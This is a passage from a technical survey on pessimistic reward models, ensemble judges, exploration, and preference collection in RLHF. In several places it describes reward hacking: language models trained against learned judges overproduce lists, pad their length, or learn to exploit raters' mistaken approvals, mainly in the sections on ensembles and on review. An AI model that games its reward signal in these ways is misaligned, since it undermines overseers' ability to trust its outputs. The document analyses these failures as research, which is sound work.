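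When Coste and colleagues trained the language model against the judges, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. They then added a small penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from the original model's. With a pessimistic ensemble, a penalty weight of 0.01 was enough to eliminate the rest, while training against a single judge required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered quality.

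This design can't show whether the ensemble rejects outputs that people would value but the larger judge would score poorly. Eisenstein and colleagues used real human comparisons and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes and trained five judges from each network. The judges were about equally accurate on familiar data, but two judges from different pretrained networks disagreed on the best of 16 outputs more than half the time.

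Ensembles of judges built on different pretrained networks worked best. In a test on summaries of online posts, the outputs selected by such an ensemble beat the model's outputs without selection 90% of the time, as scored by a larger judge, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble built on one pretrained network and 85.3% for a single judge. Subtracting the standard deviation of the judges' scores from their mean seldom improved on using the mean alone.

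Even in the best ensembles, the judges shared mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against one, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length when the judges had learned from human preferences. When the judges checked facts, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely but the summary less useful. All the judges in the ensemble scored these changes highly, so disagreement between them could not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training pushes outputs so far from the human data that all the judges extrapolate in the same wrong way.

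A later paper shows how the rules for combining scores are related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, propose that a judge should produce a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number. Their pessimistic score is

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)].

The formula gives the mean when β is very large and approaches the lowest possible reward as β approaches zero. In between, it gives roughly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. If the rewards in the worked example are normally distributed, the novel output scores higher when β is above about 0.15. The formula puts the rules on one scale, but someone still has to choose β.

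### Training the judge to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do without an explicit uncertainty estimate. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary judge and repeats two steps:

1. For each prompt, draw a set of outputs from a language model and select the one that the current judge scores highest.
2. Adjust the judge to lower that output's score relative to a reference output, while still predicting the recorded comparisons well.

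An overrated output loses its high score unless the comparisons support that score. The same adjustment can lower the score of a good novel output, which the comparisons may not support either. If the set of candidate judges contains the true reward, the selected outputs are guaranteed to be nearly as good as those of any best-of-N policy that the comparisons cover, but the guarantee does not extend to policies they don't cover.

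Xu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter summarization model against each judge, with and without a KL divergence penalty. Another language model then compared its summaries with human-written ones.

| Judge | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |
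| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary judge led the model to write very poor summaries, and the pessimistic judge prevented this. Adding the KL penalty to the pessimistic judge lowered the win rate by 4.8 points. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that keeping a model close to the original excludes good behavior.

The table supports a weaker version of that claim. Good summaries exist far from the original model, but they were hardly better than the best ones found nearby, at 40.8% against 40.2%. PET's advantage was clearer in a second task, continuing movie reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 for positive sentiment against 95.0 for the best alternative. The model that produced these scores had also labeled the training data.

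### Pessimism at the moment of selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) leave the judge unchanged and change how a system uses its scores in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure the judge's error ε by averaging its squared error over the outputs that the language model normally writes. Their coverage coefficient C is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the comparator's outputs y, where π is the comparator and π_ref is the language model. If the comparator always gives the same output, C is one over the probability that the language model writes it.

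They prove that for any selection method and any permitted C of at least 16, there is a case in which the loss is at least

(1/4) × √(C × ε²).

A judge with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare outputs. Suppose ε² is 0.0001 and the language model writes a certain output once in 10,000 tries. The judge could be wrong about that output by a full point without raising its average error above ε². It might give a terrible output a 1 or an excellent output a 0. With C = 10,000, the bound on the loss is 0.25.

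For best-of-N selection, Huang and colleagues bound the loss by roughly C/N + √N × ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. Drawing more candidates makes both a good output and a badly overrated one more likely to appear. With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the sum is lowest at about 217 candidates, where it is 0.22. At 10,000 candidates it is about 1.

The alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight of max(0, (r̂ − t)/β), setting the threshold t so that the weights average 1. It then draws candidates from the language model and accepts each with probability proportional to its weight. With a well-chosen β, the loss is of order √(C × ε²), which matches the lower bound, and drawing more candidates does not weaken the guarantee.

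This method needs no estimate of u because it limits how much more likely any output can become. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no output can become more than 11 times as likely. An output that the language model writes once in 10,000 tries is then chosen at most about 11 times in 10,000, even if it is excellent and the judge scores it correctly. A smaller β raises the limit but gives the judge's errors more influence.

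Huang and colleagues tested the pessimistic method on math and chemistry questions with four judges, using up to 8,192 candidates per question. With the weakest judge on grade-school math, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's unselected answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest judge, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. For one language model, the pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of 12 task-judge combinations, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

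Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that this form of pessimism treats all unusual outputs alike and so blocks some that are better. They return to penalizing each output separately, giving it the score r̂ − λα. Here α is the squared error of a small network trained to reproduce the judge's internal features on typical outputs, and it tends to be larger for unfamiliar ones.

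The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the system chooses from 512 candidates. "Penalty alone" picks the most typical output without using the judge's score.

| Test | Judge alone | Penalty alone | Judge with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school math | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500, harder math | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

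The penalty helped on all three tests, although Yu and colleagues had trained the small network only on grade-school math. On the two harder tests, the judge did so badly that ignoring its scores worked best. The most typical outputs were correct more often than the highest-rated ones, so staying close to familiar behavior helped regardless of the judge's scores. Pessimistic agents trained on wrong rewards did well for a similar reason.

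With the same penalty weight, accuracy on grade-school math was 81.0% when the small network learned the judge's own features and 74.9% when it learned those of a random network. Larger networks that reproduced the features more accurately tended to give worse penalties, because they also reproduced the features of unfamiliar outputs well.

### Are good novel outputs rejected?

No published study appears to have measured how often an uncertainty penalty makes a judge reject good novel outputs. Yu and colleagues plausibly argue that InferenceTimePessimism does this, but they do not count any cases. The problem would not show up in their accuracy figures either, because a system that rejects an original solution and returns a routine one with the same answer gets full marks.

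The two sample outputs show what the tests can detect. The penalty moved a wordy, wrong answer from 1st to 996th out of 1,000, and a short, correct answer in the expected format from 976th to 1st. To detect whether the penalty also demotes good outputs, people would have to rate outputs that have high estimates but lose because of the penalty, in a task where originality has value.

Studies of creative writing come closer to such a task, but they examine the judge's estimates, not a penalty. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a language model judge favored stories written by language models. Its scores differed significantly from human scores on all 11 dimensions of creativity, although neither it nor the human judges knew who wrote each story. A judge like this can undervalue unfamiliar writing even without a penalty.

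The bias doesn't always run in that direction. *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* (2026) found that six language models consistently judged creativity mainly by novelty and gave less weight to usefulness. A judge that overrates novelty might benefit from a penalty on unfamiliar outputs.

### Two errors with one setting

A pessimistic judge can reject a good novel output and accept a bad one at the same time. Suppose five judges all overrate padded lists and give one an average of 0.85, with an uncertainty of 0.02, although its true value is 0.40. This list beats the familiar output from the earlier example at every k, because it has a higher estimate and a smaller penalty. It also beats the good novel output once k exceeds about 0.18. A stronger penalty therefore makes the judge more likely to reject the good novel output, and doesn't stop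 it from accepting the padded list.

Accepting the first error makes the most sense when a system optimizes hard against the judge. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a high estimate and a large uncertainty. Such outputs hardly matter if the language model writes only one, but if it writes 1,000 candidates, there is a 63% chance that at least one is of this kind, and a judge without a penalty will often choose it. Training against the judge can make such outputs common, as happened with the lists.

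Whether to accept these outputs depends on what fraction of them are good. If a good one is worth 0.30 more than the familiar alternative and a bad one 0.40 less, accepting them is better on average only when more than 57% are good. The earlier figure of 84% is above this threshold, but it does not apply to an output chosen from many for its high estimate, because that choice favors overrated outputs. The 7.2% win rate in Xu and colleagues' experiment shows how bad the outputs can be when the search is unrestrained. Rejecting them loses little if the familiar alternative is already acceptable.

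The case against is strongest when the judge is supposed to represent the values people would hold on reflection. Past ratings show what raters preferred at the time. Let r* be the value of an output on reflection, and suppose the ratings follow r* + b, where b is the raters' shared bias. If a* is the best output on reflection and â is the one the judge picks, a valid pessimistic guarantee gives

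r*(a*) − r*(â) ≤ 2 × penalty(a*) + b(â) − b(a*).

More ratings of a* reduce its penalty but leave the difference in bias unchanged. Suppose someone in 1850 had trained a judge on ratings of political essays. Few raters would have seen an essay supporting votes for women, so the penalty would have been large. Many who did see one would have rated it poorly, so more ratings would have shrunk the penalty but kept the estimate low. If a language model then learned from this judge, it would write fewer such essays, and people would have fewer occasions to reconsider their views.

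Removing the penalty would not solve this, because the estimate for an unfamiliar output is also an extrapolation from past ratings. A judge from 1850 with k = 0 would still give the essay a low score if it resembled essays that raters disliked. If the judge's estimate were high, it would favor the essay, but it would also favor any other unfamiliar essay it happened to overrate. A developer therefore has good reason not to train a powerful model toward outputs with low penalized scores, but should not take those scores as evidence of what people would reject on reflection.

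## What new information lets a pessimistic system accept better behavior?

In the bandit with actions A, B and C, the pessimistic learner stays with A, although the untried action C has a true mean of 0.95. If C were tried and its average matched its true mean, its lower bound would be 0.5505 after 15 trials, just below A's 0.5511. After 16 trials it would be 0.563, and the learner would choose C.

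LCB never makes the first of these 16 trials, so the data has to come from elsewhere. It could come from an algorithm that explores, a person who sometimes acts in the learner's place or, for a value judge, people who rate a new kind of output.

### Optimism reverses the sign

Optimistic methods such as UCB add the penalty that LCB subtracts. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual argument for optimism. A learner that tries an action it views optimistically either earns a high reward or, if that view is wrong, gets data that improves its later estimates.

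Suppose UCB takes over the example log and begins, as it usually does, by trying each untried action once. If C's rewards match its true mean, UCB chooses C 21 times in a row before B's upper bound becomes the highest. By then LCB would also prefer C. If C gave no reward, its upper bound would fall below A's after six trials, which would earn 3.6 less in total than choosing A each time.

A pessimist's typical mistake is to underrate a good action, and that mistake keeps it from collecting the data that would correct it.

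Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, explains that an online learner creates its own coverage, while an offline learner is limited to the coverage in its dataset. Xie, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Finetuning*, compare how many runs each needs in a process with H steps, S states and |A| actions per state. To come within a small ε of the optimal value, the best online methods need on the order of H³S|A|/ε² runs, and the best offline methods need H³SC*/ε², ignoring logarithms, where C* measures how poorly the data cover the optimal policy. Exploration thus replaces C*, which may be infinite, with the number of actions.

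### When old data saves new trials

A learner that can explore often has an old dataset or policy as well. In policy finetuning, the setting that Xie, Jiang and colleagues introduce, the learner may run any policy it likes and also knows a reference policy, which covers the optimal policy with a coefficient of at most C*. One might expect a mixture of old and new behavior to need less data than either alone. Xie, Jiang and colleagues prove that in the worst case it doesn't. For C* of 2 or more, every algorithm needs on the order of

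H³S × min(C*, |A|)/ε²

runs. The learner can reach this rate by running only the reference policy and learning offline if C* is below |A|, or by ignoring the reference and exploring from scratch if it is above.

The proof uses problems in which the reference policy chooses evenly among a few actions, one of which is the best. The learner can rule out all other actions, but it still has to try each of these few, which the reference policy already does. *On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (2025) finds the same pattern in a related setting, where a learner that knows how well its offline data covers good behavior gains nothing in the worst case by adding online data.

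The result changes when the reference policy covers only part of the optimal policy's path. Suppose it covers the first h steps with coefficient C and guarantees nothing afterwards. Xie, Jiang and colleagues' hybrid algorithm, HOOVI, works in two stages:

1. It follows the reference policy for h steps, then explores optimistically to the end of the run. This produces a policy for the later steps and a lower bound on that policy's value in each state.
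2. It collects more runs of the reference policy's first h steps and applies pessimistic value iteration to them, using the lower bounds from the first stage as the values of the states reached.

For small ε, HOOVI needs on the order of [H²hSC + (H − h)³S|A|C²]/ε² runs. The table shows this number as a multiple of S/ε² for H = 20, |A| = 10 and C = 2, without constants or logarithmic factors.

| Steps that the reference policy covers | HOOVI | Exploring from scratch |
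|---|---|---|
| First 18 of 20 | 14,720 | 80,000 |
| First 10 | 48,000 | 80,000 |
| First 5 | 139,000 | 80,000 |

A good start saves many runs when only a short stretch at the end needs exploration. When the uncovered stretch is long, the learner does better if it ignores the reference policy. Acting at random after the covered steps would also make C* finite, but with ten random steps, C* could be on the order of 10 billion.

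The gap can also lie anywhere in the run. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning*, let the dataset miss a share σ of the optimal policy's occupancy and define C*(σ) as the coverage coefficient for the rest. Their algorithm first estimates where the dataset and other policies go. It then collects new runs with two policies, one that imitates the dataset and one that explores, and finally applies a pessimistic offline method to the old and new data together. It needs on the order of

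- H³S × C*(σ)/ε² runs in total, old and new, and
- H³S|A| × min(Hσ, 1)/ε² new runs.

Hσ is the average number of uncovered state-action pairs that the optimal policy uses in a run. If that policy uses one such pair in 5% of runs, Hσ is 0.05, and the algorithm needs a twentieth as many new runs as exploring from scratch. In the bandit with action C, the optimal policy always uses an uncovered action, so Hσ is 1 and, by this measure, the old data doesn't reduce the number of new runs needed.

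Li, Zhan and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound, which concerns the worst problem for a given C*. Their algorithm gains when the data cover most of the optimal policy's path well and a small part barely or not at all, a pattern C* does not capture. The theorem also applies only to very large datasets, because part of the proof requires more than H¹⁸S¹⁴|A|¹⁴ new runs, or about 70 trillion for a problem with two steps, two states and two actions. The result is therefore useful for understanding how data needs scale as ε shrinks, but of little use for realistic amounts of data.

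Similar ideas apply to larger problems. *Actor-Critics Can Achieve Optimal Sample Efficiency* (2025) divides the state-action pairs into one part for offline data and another for online exploration, and measures the dataset's coverage only on the first. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) describes an earlier result in which a dataset with good coverage reduces the main term in the data requirement from order 1/ε² to 1/ε^(8/5). For ε = 0.01, the term falls from 10,000 to about 1,600, again ignoring constants.

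### Exploration without optimism

Old data can also make learning computationally easier. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple algorithm called Hy-Q that uses neither a bonus nor a penalty. In each round, Hy-Q runs the policy that looks best under its current Q-function, adds the results to its data, and refits the Q-function to the old and new data together.

The refitted function is nearly consistent with the offline data in every round. If it is also accurate where its own policy goes, that policy is at least about as good as any policy the offline data covers. If it is inaccurate there, the policy must be reaching situations that the earlier data doesn't cover, and the next refit will use the data collected from them. Under the paper's assumptions about the environment, this can happen only a limited number of times.

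Like a pessimistic learner, Hy-Q is therefore guaranteed to do only about as well as the best covered policy. In the example log, Hy-Q would try B, which has the highest average, and the new data would show whether B's ten good trials were luck. It would try C only if its estimate for C happened to be high. Data collected by a greedy policy reliably corrects overestimates, but the policy may never try an action it underestimates.

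Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare and hard to find. With 100,000 recorded steps, some or all from an expert, it learned nearly ten times as fast as an online method designed for this game. A pessimistic offline method failed on the same datasets. Hy-Q uses a fixed, sizable number of recorded steps in every update. Otherwise, new data would gradually outweigh them, and the learner could lose what it learned from the expert.

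*Finetuning from Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that algorithms designed for offline data, including pessimistic ones, improve slowly when they continue training on new data collected online. Switching to a standard online algorithm can work well, but the policy's performance sometimes collapses at the start of online training.

### Which outputs should people rate?

New information for a value judge means new ratings. Chen and colleagues distinguish offline RLHF, which uses a fixed set of preferences, from online RLHF, which collects more during training. People's time is expensive, so it matters which outputs they rate.

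In the earlier example of a penalized judge, the good novel output lost to the familiar one at k = 2. It would win if its uncertainty fell from 0.30 to below 0.20 and its estimated score did not drop. If uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of ratings, this reduction takes slightly more than 2.25 times as many ratings of that output.

Active preference learning looks for the comparisons that are most informative for the judge. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) selects pairs of outputs adaptively and gives a bound on the number of labels that depends on the particular problem instead of the worst case. The choice of pairs matters in the four-output example of Zhu and colleagues, where the single comparison of outputs 2 and 3 had a 27% chance of favoring the worse one. Eight more comparisons of that pair would reduce the chance of a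 wrong majority to under 7%, but adding even a million comparisons of outputs 1 and 2 instead would leave it at 27%.

### Why old ratings go out of date

Developers usually start with ratings of the original language model's outputs. Training against the judge then changes what the model writes, so the old ratings may cover the new outputs poorly. Suppose the original model uses a certain style of argument in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, and the trained model uses it in half. About 10 of 10,000 ratings of the original model's outputs would concern this style, compared with about 5,000 of 10,000 ratings of the trained model's outputs, which would make the estimate of the style's value about 22 times as precise.

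Fresh ratings can also reveal mistakes that all the judges in an ensemble share, such as overrating lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared four schedules for collecting preferences, using a language model with 9 billion parameters:

- The offline method collected all comparisons from the original model before training.
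- The periodic method collected new ones from the latest model after every 25,600 comparisons, and retrained the judge and the language model each time.
- The online method updated both models after every 64 comparisons.
- The fourth method was also online but used an estimate of the judge's uncertainty to select the outputs for comparison.

With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the fourth method performed as well as the offline method did with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate that a million comparisons would match a billion, but this goes far beyond their data, which had only 200,000 training prompts. They also note that periodic collection helps more when it happens more often, though frequent retraining from scratch soon takes too much compute.

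Active selection accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The online methods also update continually and add a small positive adjustment to the training signal, without which performance eventually collapsed. A larger model trained on real human feedback replaced the human raters and also measured final performance, so if it misjudged some kind of output, the error would affect both training and testing.

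### Gathering new ratings is not always enough

Collecting ratings of the current model's outputs helps only with outputs that the model writes. Xie, Foster and colleagues call this passive exploration and prove that it can fail badly. They study online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate judge. A coefficient β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the original.

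One example is a bandit with two actions, in which the original model very rarely takes the better one. With a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½ × e^(1/(8β)) rounds loses at least 1/8. That period lasts about 134,000 rounds when β = 0.01 and 36 billion when β = 0.005. A smaller β gives the model more freedom to change, but the model can't learn from the better action until it takes it.

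Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) adds a term to DPO's training objective that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the original model, leaving more for other responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues show that this acts as a form of optimism. The number of comparisons required then depends on a coefficient that measures how hard it would be to cover all candidate policies with the best possible data distribution, instead of on how well the original model covers them. In the two-action bandit, this coefficient is at most 2.

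The guarantee assumes that the original model gives every response some positive probability, however small, and that the set of candidate models contains the best one. The number of comparisons required also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so raising that range from 1 to 3 multiplies the number by about 3,000. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer methods that avoid this exponential growth by measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards.

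In a small experiment, Xie, Foster and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each, using preferences from another model. The scores below come from two tests of chat quality.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| DPO, three rounds | 27.3 | 24.9 |
| XPO, three rounds | 29.4 | 27.2 |
| Earlier model trained with four times as many generated responses | 31.7 | 23.1 |

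XPO scores about 2 points higher than DPO on each test, but repeated training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points. The result is therefore encouraging but doesn't establish whether the added term helps. The tests also measure general quality, so they can't show whether XPO found good responses that DPO would have missed.

### Asking a mentor

A system can also leave exploration to a person. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) analyzes an idealized agent that sometimes lets a mentor choose its next action. The mentor may be a human or a policy that developers already consider safe.

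The agent has a list of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, it takes the most probable models until they make up more than a chosen share of the total probability, say 95%, and finds the policy with the highest value in the worst of them. To decide whether to defer to its mentor, it samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. The agent defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

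Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists contain the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that every reward it actually receives is above some positive minimum. They don't assume that situations repeat or that mistakes are reversible. With probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least about as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero.

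The safety result concerns events that have never happened. For each such event that the agent's models can represent, the list includes a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No data can refute this model before the event. If the agent considers this model, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the model's initial probability. If w is one in a million, β must be 0.99999995 to bring this bound down to 5%.

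This protection blocks good new actions as well as bad ones. In the example bandit, choosing C for the first time is also unprecedented, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent leaves that choice to the mentor. Suppose the mentor chooses A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, and LCB adds these choices to its log. After about 160 of the mentor's decisions, the log contains 16 choices of C, which is enough for LCB to switch to it. LCB then earns 0.95 per choice, while the mentor averages 0.635. The learner never switches to C if the mentor never chooses it.

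The mentor's behavior is now the reference, but the agent can still outperform the mentor by repeating the mentor's better actions more often. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor flips a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. But as β approaches 1, the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero, provided the agent's models can represent which actions those are.

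These results hold in the limit, and Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how many questions the agent asks or how long it takes to match the mentor. They note that general regret bounds are impossible when the environment may contain traps, which are mistakes that no later action can undo. The agent is also intractable to compute for realistic sets of models.

### The price of a trial

Trying an action can do harm. Suppose C gives 0.95 if it is good and −9 if it is bad, a single trial shows which, and the learner can return to A afterwards. A bad trial gives 9.6 less than A, and a good action gives 0.35 more than A per use. If the learner faces 1,000 decisions, trying C increases the expected total reward when the probability that C is good exceeds about 3%. For 10 decisions, it must exceed 73%. If a bad trial is irreversible, the losses may continue for as long as the gains would have.

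An average also doesn't show who is harmed. Testing a treatment may benefit later patients but harm the first ones. Steier points out that a clinical trial can't keep assigning patients to a harmful treatment for thousands of rounds while an algorithm learns.

A value judge often avoids this problem, because people can rate an essay without publishing it. Rating works less well for advice whose quality becomes clear only after someone follows it, or for a program that has to run in the real world.

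Raters must also be able to recognize a good output. Xie, Foster and colleagues are hopeful about this because checking a proof or program is often much easier than producing one. Where checking is hard, new ratings may contain little information. If raters choose the better of two outputs 73% of the time, about 10 comparisons give a 95% chance that the majority is right. If they choose it 55% of the time, reaching the same chance takes about 270. If they choose it only 45% of the time, perhaps because the better output looks strange, more comparisons make a wrong majority more likely.

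Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to act well, while a rater has to assess something the rater might never have written. Cohen and Hutter observe that a person may not recognize that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if that person would never carry it out. Demonstrations can therefore be more trustworthy than approval, but they limit the system to behavior that somebody can demonstrate.

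Finally, a language model may learn to exploit the review. Suppose a system sends raters 1,000 uncertain outputs, 50 of them good, and the raters approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. They approve 45 good outputs and about 48 bad ones, so just under half of the approved outputs are good. In the earlier example, accepting novel outputs was worthwhile only if more than 57% were good, so this review isn't reliable enough. If training then rewards the model for approval, the model will write more outputs like the approved ones, including the bad ones the raters mistook for good.

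A second, independent review would raise the good share to about 94%, but it would add nothing if both raters missed the same mistakes. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a system for actively choosing preference data, warns that such systems may amplify annotators' biases and that stronger judges may increase the risk of reward hacking. It recommends giving annotators clear instructions and monitoring for changes in the outputs and for judge failures. Developers could also have specialists spend much longer reviewing a random sample of approved outputs, which would show how often bad ones get through if the specialists can recognize them.
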